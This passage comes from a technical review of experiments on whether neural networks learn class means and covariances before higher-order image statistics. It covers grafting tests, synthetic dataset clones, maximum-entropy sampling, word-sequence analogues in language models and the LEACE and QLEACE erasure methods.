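
| Training step | Images seen | Passes through the training set | Target-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,048 | 0.04 | Rises above chance on CQN edits |
| 512 | 65,536 | 1.3 | Peaks on CQN edits |
| 1,024 | 131,072 | 2.6 | Peaks at over 40% for ConvNeXt on Gaussian-transport edits |
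| 4,096 | 524,288 | 10.5 | No longer raised on CQN edits |
| 65,536 | 8,388,608 | 168 | Often below chance |

The step numbers are approximate because Belrose and colleagues describe the curves in powers of two. They give a number only for the ConvNeXt peak and show the other results as curves.

CQN edits raise the score only during the first 6% of training, and both peaks fall within the first 2%. By the ConvNeXt peak, the network had trained on each image fewer than three times.

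The peaks come in the order that the distributional simplicity bias predicts. A frog image edited by CQN to have ship statistics has the pixel means of ships but keeps much of the covariance and higher-order structure of frogs. Once a network begins to use covariances, it has more evidence for "frog" in these images, and the score should fall. Gaussian transport also replaces the covariances, leaving only higher-order structure to indicate a frog, so the score should keep rising for longer. The curves fit this account, but the evidence for the order is weak because the two peaks are only one doubling apart, and Belrose and colleagues state the timing of the second-order peak only for ConvNeXt.

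Model size made very little difference to the curves, each of which averages three random seeds. The ConvNeXts ranged from about 4 to 29 million parameters, so the early reliance on low-order statistics probably did not occur because the networks were too small to learn anything else.

Both peaks fall within the warm-up of ConvNeXt and Swin, when the learning rate was still below its maximum, so the low-order phase might be a by-product of small early steps. However, RegNet-Y had no warm-up and still showed the rise on CQN edits, with a peak near step 512, which is evidence against that explanation. Its runs differed in architecture, optimiser and schedule all at once, so they can't separate the effects of these three changes, but the pattern still appeared.

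### Results on the other datasets

Some rise and fall appeared on every dataset, though its size varied a great deal.

On CIFARNet, the curves looked much like those on CIFAR-10, except that the highest accuracies on second-order images were somewhat lower. Belrose and colleagues suggest that networks may learn to use higher-order statistics sooner when images have more pixels. But CIFARNet also has different photographs from CIFAR-10, and four times as many, so by step 1,024 a network has seen only about two thirds of them, each once. The larger images also have many more directions in which Gaussian transport can amplify noise. Training on the same photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels would isolate the effect of resolution.

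On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, accuracy declined only modestly late in training. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the images being so simple that means and covariances are enough to generate very realistic examples. A handwritten 3 given the means and covariances of 8s may come to look like an 8, in which case even a classifier that relies on the shape of the strokes could sensibly answer "8". On these datasets, a high score at the end of training therefore doesn't mean that the network still depends on low-order statistics alone.

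SVHN was the outlier, because no network ever exceeded chance on its first-order synthetic images. Belrose and colleagues suspect this is due to the extreme variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds in photographs of house numbers. A simplified example shows how variety can make class means useless for telling digits apart. Suppose half of the 3s are light on a dark wall, with strokes at 0.9 and background at 0.1, and the other half are the reverse. Every pixel then averages 0.5, whether it lies on the stroke or not, and the same happens for the 8s. The covariances still depend on the digit's shape, because two stroke pixels are always both light or both dark, which gives them a covariance of 0.16, while a stroke pixel and a background pixel have a covariance of −0.16.

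The phrase "synthetic images" fits the paper's generated images better than its edited photographs, but the same reasoning applies to grafting. If the class means hardly differ, a bounded shift hardly changes the image, and a good network should still classify it as the original digit. Belrose and colleagues had to cut the learning rate for ConvNeXt and Swin tenfold on SVHN for training to converge, so step numbers there aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

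### How much a 40% peak proves

At its best checkpoint, ConvNeXt assigned the target class to somewhat over 40% of the Gaussian-transported images and another class to more than half. This supports a weaker claim than the one in Belrose and colleagues' abstract, that early in training networks treat the edited images "as if they were drawn from the target class".

However, a network that has barely begun training misclassifies many real photographs too, so its score on edited images should be compared with its accuracy on real ones rather than with 100%. If a network recognises 60% of real ships at step 1,024, then a score of 40% on frogs with ship statistics is two thirds of what one could expect if it treated those frogs exactly like real ships. Belrose and colleagues plot accuracy on unedited validation images beside the scores for edited ones, which allows this comparison at every checkpoint,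 although they don't calculate the ratio. Low-order statistics also allow only limited accuracy. A linear classifier, which can only exploit differences between class means, gets roughly 40% of real CIFAR-10 test images right. A score of 40% is therefore compatible with strong control by low-order statistics, but the score alone doesn't establish it.

The result shows that the grafted statistics partly control the answers. Responses that did not depend on the target class could score at most 11.1%, so the statistics must have caused a large part of the answers.

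The later decline is harder to interpret. Biderman and colleagues cite the U-shaped loss curves in this work as confirmation that networks become progressively sensitive to higher-order statistics. The curves support that, but they don't show that networks stop using the low-order ones. In an edited image, the two kinds of statistics are evidence for different classes, and the score shows which evidence is stronger. Suppose that throughout training the low-order statistics contribute 2 units of evidence for "ship", while the higher-order structure contributes 1 unit for "frog" at step 1,000 and 6 units at step 60,000. The network's answer changes from "ship" to "frog", although it still gives the low-order statistics the same weight. On ordinary photographs, where both kinds of evidence usually agree, such a network would still be using colour and coarse layout at the end of training.

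### Controls in the experiment and controls it lacks

The experiment varies the networks thoroughly, covering several architectures, two optimisers, five sizes and three random seeds. It also uses two first-order edits. The bounded shift is a useful check on CQN because it doesn't copy the rest of the target's marginal distribution.

Its controls on the edits themselves are weaker. Belrose and colleagues include images transported from a class to itself among their examples of Gaussian transport. These images don't control for the side effects of editing, because when the source and target statistics are the same, the matrix in the formula is the identity and the map returns the original image.

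The most useful missing measurement is the share of edited images that the network assigns to their source class. Belrose and colleagues plot only target-class accuracy and validation accuracy. If the network assigns 40% of edited images to the target class, the other 60% could go mostly to the source class, which would mean that evidence for the two classes is competing, or mostly to the other eight classes, which would mean that the images confuse the network. Source-class accuracy would also show whether a late target score below 10% reflects a return to the source class. Measuring it would take only a second count on the same predictions.

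They also did not test a random affine map of equal size. Such a map could stretch and shrink the images by the same amounts as the transport matrix, but along random directions, and add a random shift as large as the real difference in means. Because this map is not aimed at any class, it should not produce a target score of 40%. Testing it would show how much of the loss of source answers comes from disturbing an image that much. Biderman and colleagues similarly see a need for explicit random baselines in interpretability research when researchers test explanations on data unlike the data that produced them.

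Gaussian transport changes both means and covariances, so the 40% peak can't be attributed to covariances alone. The map T(x) = m + A(x − m), which keeps the source mean m and changes only the covariance, would separate the two contributions. It uses the matrix A that the experiment already requires.

Finally, the published scores are averages over all pairs of classes. An average of 40% could mean that grafts work about 40% of the time for every pair, or that they almost always work for some pairs, such as cars and trucks, and almost never for others, such as ships and frogs. Separate results for each of the 90 pairs would show whether success depends on how far apart the classes' statistics are, as one would expect if the network were responding to them.

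### Whether unnatural images explain the effect

Gaussian transport can leave speckle and out-of-range pixel values in an image. Quirke and Belrose report that the same kind of map made a picture of a ship less intelligible. The networks in the grafting experiment might therefore have been responding to the strangeness of the images rather than to the target class's statistics.

Strangeness alone can't explain a score of 40%, because responses that don't depend on the target can score at most 11.1%. The artefacts would have to differ between targets in a way that matches what the network has learned about each class. This is plausible. If frog photographs contain more fine-grained variation than ship photographs, perhaps because of grass and leaves, then the map from ships to frogs amplifies fine detail, and a network may respond to the resulting speckle as it does to foliage. But the amount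 of fine-grained variation is part of the covariance matrix. Apart from estimation errors, the edited ships have as much of it as real frogs do, so a network that responds to it is responding to a second-order statistic of the target class. The network may not use the statistic as it does on real photographs, though, where fine detail is concentrated in leaves and edges instead of being spread out as noise.

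The 40% peak may overstate how much the network relies on low-order statistics when the rest of the image is intact. Gaussian transport mixes all the pixels of an image, which can degrade the edges and shapes that identify the original object. The edit then removes evidence for the source class as well as adding evidence for the target class. A network that would classify a clean frog in ship colours as a frog may classify a blurred or speckled one as a ship.

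The first-order edits help with this problem. CQN leaves objects recognisable, at least in the example that Belrose and colleagues show, and still raised target-class accuracy above chance in all three families of network. The bounded shift changes each pixel's values even less. The late results are also evidence that the edits don't destroy the source class. Belrose and colleagues test the same edits at every checkpoint, and wherever a late network scores well below 10%, it must be detecting enough of the original object to avoid the target class. The early network had the same information in its input but had not yet learned to use it.

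Optimising pixels directly could give a cleaner test of second-order grafting. Quirke and Belrose used this method to remove class differences, with a penalty for moving far from the original picture, and the objects remained easy to identify. Aiming for the mean and covariance of a target class instead of a common average would produce, for example, frogs with ship statistics and fewer visible artefacts than Gaussian transport leaves. Comparing the scores of networks early in training on these images with their scores after Gaussian transport would show how much the artefacts matter.

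### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the grafting test in 2025 or 2026, either on larger images or on other kinds of network. Researchers have instead used other methods in these years to look for the same order of learning.

The closest experiment is by Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*. They also trained a network on ordinary images and tested it throughout training on images that mix the properties of two classes. Their small two-layer network learned to distinguish cotton from lace in photographs, using patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase). In textures like these, whose statistics are about the same everywhere in the image, the amplitudes determine the covariances, and the phases carry only higher-order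 structure. Ricci and colleagues made a second test set by swapping the phases between the two classes.

At first, the network classified the swapped images by their amplitudes about as well as it classified the originals. Later in training, it did worse on the swapped images than on the originals, which means that it had begun to use the phases. Ricci and colleagues averaged the curves over eight random initialisations. The design avoids one ambiguity of the grafting test, because the network has no third class to choose, so every answer that doesn't follow the amplitudes follows the phases. However, a two-layer network that separates two textures is far simpler than a ConvNeXt that classifies ten kinds of object. Ricci and colleagues also trained deep convolutional networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, but there they studied how the amplitudes affect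 how quickly networks learn from the phases.

Bardone and colleagues studied generative networks, which output an image rather than a class, so target-class accuracy has no direct counterpart for them. Biderman and colleagues cite 2025 work in which language models' predictions matched the frequencies of single words very early in training, then those of pairs, then those of triples. The order of learning is comparable, but the evidence is a correlation between predictions and these frequencies, without an edit that sets different statistics against one another.

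Tests on larger images are still the most obvious omission. The bounded shift and CQN need little compute even as images grow, so a first-order grafting test on full-size photographs would take only slightly more compute than an ordinary evaluation. It would show whether the early peak shrinks as resolution increases, which seems possible based on the CIFARNet results.

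## Synthetic images that keep only chosen statistics

A frog image edited to have the statistics of ships still contains a frog, so it gives the network evidence for both classes. Synthetic images avoid this conflict because they come from a distribution that shares chosen statistics with a real class and otherwise resembles it as little as possible. Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on synthetic images and tested them on photographs. Belrose and colleagues did the reverse.

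### Four clones of CIFAR-10

A clone is a synthetic copy of a dataset that reproduces some of its statistics. Refinetti and colleagues used four clones of CIFAR-10 and counted how many steps a network could train on each clone before it did worse than a network trained on the original photographs. The counts in the table are for ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers.

| Clone | Source of the images | What each class shares with the real class | Steps matched |
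|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussians | One Gaussian per class, with equal spread in every direction | Mean | No count given |
| Gaussian mixture | One Gaussian per class, with a fitted covariance | Mean and covariance | About 50 |
| GAN images | One image generator per class | Mean, covariance and some higher-order structure, all approximate | About 1,000 |
| cifar5m | A diffusion model, with labels from a strong classifier | Most visible structure | About 2,000 |

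A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Standard GAN training produced attractive images with the wrong covariances and sometimes the wrong means, so Refinetti and colleagues used the Wasserstein version, whose loss estimates an optimal transport distance between generated and real images. During training, the means and covariances of the generated images approached those of CIFAR-10. The existing cifar5m dataset contains images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step.

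Refinetti and colleagues rank cifar5m above the GAN images partly because of two accuracy figures that are not comparable. A ResNet18 that scored 94% on photographs classified 80% of the GAN images correctly, whereas the 89% figure for cifar5m comes from a network trained on cifar5m and tested on photographs. Better evidence for the ranking is that a ResNet18 trained on cifar5m reached a higher final accuracy on photographs than one trained on the GAN images.

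Refinetti and colleagues modelled each colour channel separately in their Gaussian mixture, so the clone apparently lacks the covariances between red, green and blue values. They also clipped values outside the permitted range, which slightly alters the means and covariances. Training on a Gaussian clone with the full covariance matrix might have matched training on real images for longer than 50 steps.

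### How long the clones kept up

Refinetti and colleagues trained each ResNet18 from the same initial weights, on either photographs or a clone, and tested all of them on real images throughout training. They repeated the training three times, varying the order of the images and the random crops and flips. A full run lasted 200 passes through the data, or about 78,000 steps.

For the first 50 steps, a network trained only on Gaussian noise images classified real photographs as well as one trained on photographs. By then it had processed 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set. Networks trained on synthetic images that more closely matched the photographs' statistics performed as well for longer, as the conjecture predicts.

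These 50 steps don't necessarily conflict with the grafting experiment, where the response to grafted means and covariances peaked around step 1,024, because the two numbers measure different things. A Gaussian clone falls behind as soon as higher-order structure gives the other network any advantage, whereas grafted statistics can keep determining the answer until that structure outweighs them. The experiments also used different networks, optimisers and learning rates, so their step counts aren't directly comparable.

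The same general pattern appeared in a two-layer network, in LeNet (a small convolutional network from the 1990s), in the much deeper DenseNet121 and in a vision transformer, which, like Swin, works on image patches. But the ranking of the clones depended on the network. In the long run, the two-layer network did better after training on the Gaussian mixture than on the GAN images, while LeNet did better after training on the GAN images. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that exact means and covariances help a network as simple as the two-layer one more than the GAN's higher-order structure does.

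Random starting weights could cause the bias. A unit in a fully connected layer adds up thousands of pixel values with random, independent weights, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is close to Gaussian for almost any image. The network could then barely detect higher-order structure at the start of training. To test this, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, whose weights were large and strongly correlated. The network learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy, but it fell behind on the clones in the same order. The effect therefore does not require random initial weights.

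Results were less favourable on CIFAR-100, where the Gaussian clone matched early training for the two-layer network and LeNet, but the deeper networks diverged from it very early. Refinetti and colleagues leave open whether a more accurate clone would have matched them for longer. The clone may be inaccurate because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has at most 499 directions with any variation, while each colour channel has 1,024 pixel values. Still, the conjecture has little support from deep networks on this dataset.

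### One Gaussian per class or several

A class that includes several kinds of object may be better described by several Gaussians than by one. A network that has learned all it can from one Gaussian per class might therefore next learn a finer mixture of Gaussians rather than higher-order cumulants.

Refinetti and colleagues tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups. One group held cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses. The other held planes, cars, ships, trucks and birds, which they put with ships because both usually have blue backgrounds. One clone had a single Gaussian for each group, and the other had a Gaussian for each of the original ten classes. If LeNet had moved on to a finer mixture, training on the ten-Gaussian clone should have matched training on the real images for longer. Both clones matched it for the same number of steps, and the ten-Gaussian clone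 gave better accuracy only much later in training. This is evidence against the finer-mixture explanation, but it comes from one small network and one way of grouping the classes.

### Equal accuracy and shared features

The clone experiment compares networks by their average accuracy and loss, so it can show that low-order statistics are sufficient for the accuracy of a network early in training, but not that a network trained on photographs reached that accuracy by using them. Two networks with the same accuracy may classify different images correctly. If each is right on 40% of the test images and their successes are unrelated, both are right on only 16%.

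Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, devised a stricter comparison to find out how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can explain. Let Y be the true label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. The mutual information I(F; Y) measures how much F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) measures how much F still reveals to someone who already knows L. The performance correlation is the difference:

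μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

If μ equals I(F; Y), the network's answers add no information about the label to the linear classifier's. One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network had just caught up with the linear classifier, μ was 80% of I(F; Y). It was 31% for a random classifier that was as informative about the label as the linear one. μ therefore detects an overlap between classifiers that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee.

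Computing μ between a network trained on the Gaussian clone and one trained on photographs would make the clone experiment much stronger. The version with two groups of classes suits this well, because Nakkiran and colleagues defined μ for two classes. Refinetti and colleagues also call for finer measures than accuracy. But even if the two networks agreed on every photograph, they could be using different features, because different features can occur together in ordinary photographs.

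The reason the two networks begin to differ after step 50 is also ambiguous. The network trained on photographs has by then learned something that training on the Gaussian clone doesn't provide. This may be higher-order structure that distinguishes the classes, or it may be how to apply low-order information to real photographs, whose variation within each class is not Gaussian.

### Why no clone stops at order three

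Ideally, one clone would have the correct means, the next would add the covariances, and a third would add the third-order cumulants while keeping all higher ones at zero. But, as mentioned earlier, the last of these can't exist, because any non-zero cumulant above the second order brings infinitely many others with it. The case of a single pixel with value x shows why. The following series defines its cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on:

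K(s) = ln E(e^(sx)) = κ₁s + κ₂s²/2 + κ₃s³/6 + …

Suppose we multiply the probability of every value x by e^(sx) and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The variance of the new distribution is the second derivative K″(s), so K″(s) can't be negative for any s. If the series stopped at order three, K″(s) would be the straight line κ₂ + κ₃s, which falls below zero for some s unless κ₃ = 0.

The same argument rules out stopping at any higher odd order. The proof for even orders is longer, and Refinetti and colleagues cite a 1970 textbook by Eugene Lukacs for it.

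Images with the correct third-order cumulants must therefore also have some structure above order three. Refinetti and colleagues let generative models determine that structure, and these models imitate all orders at once with varying success. The results from the GAN images and cifar5m show that networks come to depend on finer structure than means and covariances, but not that networks use third-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

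The third- and fourth-order cumulants of the GAN images presumably differ from those of cifar5m. If the networks depended on all of these numbers, the GAN and cifar5m curves should have separated soon after both left the Gaussian curve. They stayed together for much longer, which suggests to Refinetti and colleagues that only part of each cumulant affects learning at that stage.

Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, use a generator that can depart from Gaussian data more gradually. It passes Gaussian noise through a polynomial with adjustable coefficients. Setting all coefficients above the linear one to zero gives Gaussian data, and raising them adds skewness and kurtosis. They trained a two-layer network to distinguish standard Gaussian noise from the generator's output, and also tested it on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as that output.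 The network relied on mean and covariance at first and used the higher cumulants later. A generator fitted to pictures of T-shirts from Fashion MNIST gave similar results.

Some lists of cumulants are impossible for any distribution, although Üre and colleagues argue that a suitable choice of coefficients can produce any target list. For example, excess kurtosis (which is zero for a Gaussian) can't be lower than the squared skewness minus 2. In their experiment with synthetic data, each of the 128 values depended on a separate noise value, so the classes differed only in the distributions of single values. The experiment therefore did not test whether networks learn higher-order relations between pixels.

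### The maximum-entropy principle

Belrose and colleagues settled the unavoidable extra structure with the maximum-entropy distribution, following a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx,

which is larger the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

Suppose a pixel takes values between 0 and 1 and has a known mean m. The density p(x) = e^(−a−bx) has total probability one and mean m for suitable a and b. Let q be any other density on the same interval with mean m, and write H for entropy. The average of −ln p(x) under q is a + bm, which is the same as its average under p, H(p). By Gibbs' inequality, the average under q is at least H(q). Hence H(q) ≤ H(p), so p has the maximum entropy among densities on this interval with mean m.

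Choosing a to make the total probability one gives

p(x) = b e^(−bx) / (1 − e^(−b)), with mean m = 1/b − 1/(e^b − 1).

No formula gives b directly, but Newton's method finds it quickly. For a mean of 0.3, b is about 2.67, and the density falls smoothly from about 2.87 at black to 0.20 at white. For a mean of 0.5, b is zero and all values are equally likely. Belrose and colleagues call this family the Conrad distribution, after the author of an earlier derivation.

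The argument works for any set of statistics. In *MGD*, Lempereur, Cuvelle–Magar and colleagues (2026) give the general form, a density proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of the chosen statistics. With means and covariances, the exponent is a quadratic function of the pixels, so the density is the Gaussian if the pixels can take any real value.

### Producing the samples

Belrose and colleagues used four kinds of synthetic image in their main comparison.

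Independent-pixel sampling produces the first-order images. It draws a value for each of the 3,072 positions from that pixel's distribution in the chosen class, independently of the others. A synthetic goldfish made this way looks like orange and green static. Like CQN, the method reproduces each pixel's whole marginal distribution, so it can't separate a response to a pixel's mean from a response to its spread. Sampling from the Conrad distribution would separate the two, but the plotted results use independent-pixel sampling.

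The second-order images are sampled from a Gaussian with the class's mean and covariance. Like the output of Gaussian transport, they can have pixel values outside the permitted range. If a pixel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, about 4.6% of its values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If all 3,072 pixels were like this, an average image would have about 140 values out of range.

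The other two kinds keep pixel values within the permitted range and match statistics up to the second or third order. For a single pixel, the maximum-entropy density with a given mean and variance is either a truncated bell curve or, if the variance is large enough, a U shape with most values near black or white. No practical formula exists for thousands of correlated pixels, so Belrose and colleagues started with a set of images and adjusted their pixels by gradient descent until the set had the desired statistics. At the same time, they maximised an entropy estimate based on each image's distance to its nearest neighbour, which pushes the images apart.

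This procedure only approximates maximum entropy. Lempereur and colleagues note that a related method, gradient descent on the mismatch in statistics, isn't guaranteed to reach the maximum-entropy distribution. The added entropy term should help, but distances between a few thousand images give only a crude estimate of entropy in 3,072 dimensions. The method Lempereur and colleagues propose guides random noise towards the desired statistics and, under certain assumptions, approaches maximum entropy as the amount of injected noise grows. They applied it to financial series, turbulent flows and cosmological fields. It requires solving a system with one equation per statistic, which would be impractical for the 4.7 million variances and covariances of CIFAR-10 images.

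Third-order statistics are much harder to match. For 64 × 64 colour images, the table of third-order moments has 12,288³ entries and would take nearly eight terabytes to store. Belrose and colleagues avoided computing the whole table by comparing one slice at each step. For CIFARNet, this took 36 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about a minute for the second-order samples.

The match must also be approximate. A synthetic set the size of one CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 × 3,072, or about 15 million, pixel values to adjust, which is enough to match the class's 4.7 million variances and covariances. But each class has 4.8 billion third-order moments, and the only obvious way to match all of them exactly is to reproduce the original photographs.

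### Accuracy on maximum-entropy samples

The networks were the ones from the grafting experiment, trained on ordinary photographs. The baseline is simpler than for grafted images because a synthetic image has no source class. A network whose answers don't depend on the image's class scores 10% on average, even if it labels every noise image "frog". Gaussian samples for different classes come from distributions that differ only in mean and covariance, so a score above 10% must come from these statistics. The clone experiment doesn't provide this guarantee.

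Accuracy on first-order samples peaked earlier in training, and at a lower level, than accuracy on Gaussian samples. Accuracy on second-order samples restricted to the permitted range peaked next. Belrose and colleagues plot the third-order results but don't rank them in their written summary. The order of the peaks agrees with the grafting results and supports the step from means to covariances, but it gives much less evidence about the step from the second order to the third.

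For some datasets, certain networks briefly classified independent-pixel samples more accurately than real validation images. A simple linear classifier would do the same, even though the samples look like static. Suppose ships are brighter than frogs by 0.05 at every pixel, each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 within its class, and any two pixels have a correlation of 0.2. The classifier averages all 3,072 values and predicts "ship" if the average is above the midpoint between the two class means.

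In photographs, the pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so their average varies from image to image with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the average is roughly normally distributed, the classifier is right about 59% of the time. In the independent-pixel samples, the variations cancel out, so the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.0045 and the classifier almost never makes a mistake. Gaussian samples keep the correlations between pixels, so its accuracy falls back to 59%.

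Removing higher-order structure can therefore make a task easier, which complicates the deletion criterion. High accuracy on first-order samples shows that a network responds to class differences in individual pixels. But it overstates how useful those differences are for classifying photographs, where correlated variation hides them.

### The late fall in accuracy

On most datasets, accuracy on the synthetic samples rose early, then fell by an amount that depended on how realistic the samples were. The drop was again small on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where a network that recognises shapes can still classify the synthetic samples.

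On SVHN, where the class means probably contain little information about the digit, no network beat chance on first-order samples. Synthetic SVHN digits with matched covariances are partly legible, so the second-order statistics contain information about the digit.

The fake CIFAR-10 images look like coloured static rather than airplanes or cats, so a fully trained network's failure on them is weak evidence about what it uses on photographs. Training on photographs never penalised the network for its answers to static, and the absence of edges and objects may itself affect those answers. Keeping the pixels in range removes one difference from photographs, but large differences remain. The network may have stopped responding to low-order statistics, or it may respond to them only when an image also contains a plausible object.

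The results of Nakkiran and colleagues give reason to doubt that networks discard late in training what they learned early. In their binary tasks, the performance correlation between the network and the linear classifier levelled off after the network overtook the classifier, even when training continued until the network fitted every training image. The network kept the successes that the linear classifier could explain and added others. It may have come to rely on different features for the same images, but a fall in accuracy on synthetic images doesn't show that it did.

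### Word sequences in place of moments

Belrose and colleagues extended the method to text, where the frequencies of word combinations take the place of moments. If the vocabulary consists of "apple" and "pear", each word can be represented by two numbers, (1, 0) for "apple" and (0, 1) for "pear", so "apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The product of two of these numbers from different positions is 1 only if both corresponding words occur there, so its average over many texts is the probability of that pair. The maximum-entropy text with given frequencies of adjacent pairs comes from a model in which each word depends only on the one before it. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on such texts. The loss reached its minimum earlier, and at a higher level, on texts that matched only single-word frequencies than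 on texts that matched pairs. Both losses then rose, as with images, but fell again after about step 1,024, probably because the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier part. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built clones of simple stories in which at most 3, 9 or 33 words interact. A language model trained on the real stories stopped improving much on the 3-word clone after about 10,000 steps and on the 9-word clone after about 30,000, but it kept improving on the 33-word clone until training ended. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude leftover correlations in the clones, because their sampling started from real stories. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared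 the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with the frequencies of sequences of one to five words. The agreement peaked later for longer sequences in all three architectures tested, only one of which was a transformer.

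## Training after the statistical differences between classes are erased

Grafted photographs and synthetic images show how a network responds to low-order statistics, but not how much those statistics help it learn. To test this, Quirke and Belrose edited the training images so that every class had the same low-order statistics, then trained networks on them. If networks normally learn first from differences between class means and then from differences between covariances, erasing these differences should slow learning by removing the easiest starting point.

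Edited images of frogs and ships can have the same average pixel values and covariances while the frogs keep their outlines, so a network can still learn features that distinguish the classes.

### What equal moments rule out

A linear classifier scores each class with a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values. A polynomial classifier of degree N also uses products of up to N pixel values, such as x₁x₂ or x₁²x₂, each with its own weight. The best classifier that doesn't use the image gives each class a probability equal to its share of the data.

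Quirke and Belrose prove that if every class has the same moments up to order N, no polynomial classifier of degree N can get a lower loss than the best classifier that ignores the image. The proof works for any loss that is convex in the scores, such as cross-entropy. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over the images in a class is at least the loss at their average scores. Each score is a weighted sum of products of up to N pixel values, so its average over a class is a weighted sum of the class's moments. Every class has the same moments, so the average scores are also the same for every class. The classifier's loss is therefore at least that of a classifier that gives these average scores to every image.

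The converse also holds. Suppose that no classifier of degree N does better than the best one that ignores the image. Take any product m(x) of up to N pixel values, and consider its weight in the score for "ship". At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to this weight must be zero. For cross-entropy, that derivative is the average of m(x) times the probability assigned to "ship", minus the average of m(x) counted only over ships. The best constant classifier assigns "ship" the probability P, the share of ships in the data, so

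P · E(m) − P · E(m | ship) = 0.

Dividing by P shows that the ships' moment equals the moment of the whole dataset. The same argument applies to every class and every product, so all classes must have the same moments up to order N. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved both directions for linear classifiers in *LEACE*, and Quirke and Belrose extended the results to polynomials.

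"No better than chance" here refers to loss, not accuracy. Suppose one pixel is 0.55 in 90% of class A images and 0.05 in the rest, while in class B it is 0.45 in 90% of images and 0.95 in the rest. Both classes have mean 0.5 and variance 0.0225. A cutoff at 0.5 classifies 90% of the images correctly, yet the linear or quadratic classifier with the lowest cross-entropy gives both classes a probability of 50% for every image. The other 10% of images lie far on the wrong side of the cutoff, and the loss from confidently misclassifying them would cancel the gain on the rest.

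### LEACE: one map that equalises the means

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) equalises class means by applying the same affine map to every image, whatever its class. Of all affine maps that do this, it makes the smallest average squared change to the images. The more obvious method shifts each class separately, by the difference between the overall mean and the class's own mean.

With two equally common classes, the map is easy to write down. Let δ be the difference between the class means, which is itself a kind of picture, and let m and C be the mean and covariance of all images together. Then

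T(x) = x − s(x) δ, with s(x) = δᵀC⁻¹(x − m) / (δᵀC⁻¹δ).

The number s(x) is the score of a linear classifier that separates the two classes, scaled so that their average scores differ by exactly 1. The map subtracts s(x) copies of the difference picture δ, the difference between the class means, from each image x. Because the average scores differ by 1, this makes the class means equal. Every image then has a score of zero, so this classifier can no longer separate the classes.

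CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the class means differ along at most nine of the 3,072 directions in the data. LEACE flattens the data along only those directions, which is probably why a ship picture that Quirke and Belrose edited with it looks almost unchanged.

The equality is exact only for the images used to fit the map. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which studies erasure in neural networks' internal representations, points out that it isn't guaranteed on new data. The paper also tests erasure with nonlinear classifiers, which may still identify a class even when the class means are equal.

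### QLEACE: a common covariance

If the classes have the same mean and covariance, no quadratic classifier can tell them apart either. The theorem holds for any shared mean and covariance, so Quirke and Belrose chose the pair that changes the images least on average. They call the method QLEACE, for quadratic LEACE.

Quirke and Belrose choose a common target for all classes using the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared transport distances to several given distributions. They replace each class by a Gaussian with that class's mean and covariance, weight it by the class's share of the data, and use the mean and covariance of the Gaussians' barycentre as the target. They then move each class to this target with its own Gaussian transport map. As with grafting, the classes themselves don't have to be Gaussian.

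For a single pixel, changing a class's standard deviation from σ to s contributes (σ − s)² to the squared transport distance, and shifting the mean contributes a separate term. The common s that minimizes the total across classes is therefore the weighted average of their standard deviations. Averaging the variances and taking the square root would give a larger s.

With many pixels, the barycentre's mean is still the weighted average of the class means, but its covariance S has no simple formula. It is the only positive definite solution of

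S = Σₖ λₖ (S^½ Cₖ S^½)^½,

where λₖ is the weight of class k and Cₖ its covariance. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*, solve this equation by repeating a simple step. Starting from any guess for S, they compute the Gaussian transport matrix Aₖ from the guess to each class. They average these matrices to get H = Σₖ λₖ Aₖ, replace the guess by H S H, and start again. If the guess varies too little along some direction, most of the matrices stretch it there, and so does their average. At the barycentre, the pulls towards the different classes cancel and H is the identity.

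Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues prove that this procedure converges from any positive definite starting point if at least one class covariance is positive definite. For a single pixel, it converges in one step. They also prove that the barycentre's total variance is at most the average total variance of the classes, and equals it only if all the class covariances are the same.

### How the edit can reveal the class

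QLEACE uses a different map for each class, so editing an image requires knowing its label. The map can then leave traces in the edited image that reveal the label.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and one pixel is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in class A but is 0 or 1 with equal probability in class B. Both classes have mean 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.289 for A and 0.5 for B, so the barycentre has a standard deviation of 0.394. The map for A stretches the values by a factor of 1.37, so they span about −0.18 to 1.18. The map for B shrinks the values by a factor of 0.79, which moves them to about 0.11 and 0.89.

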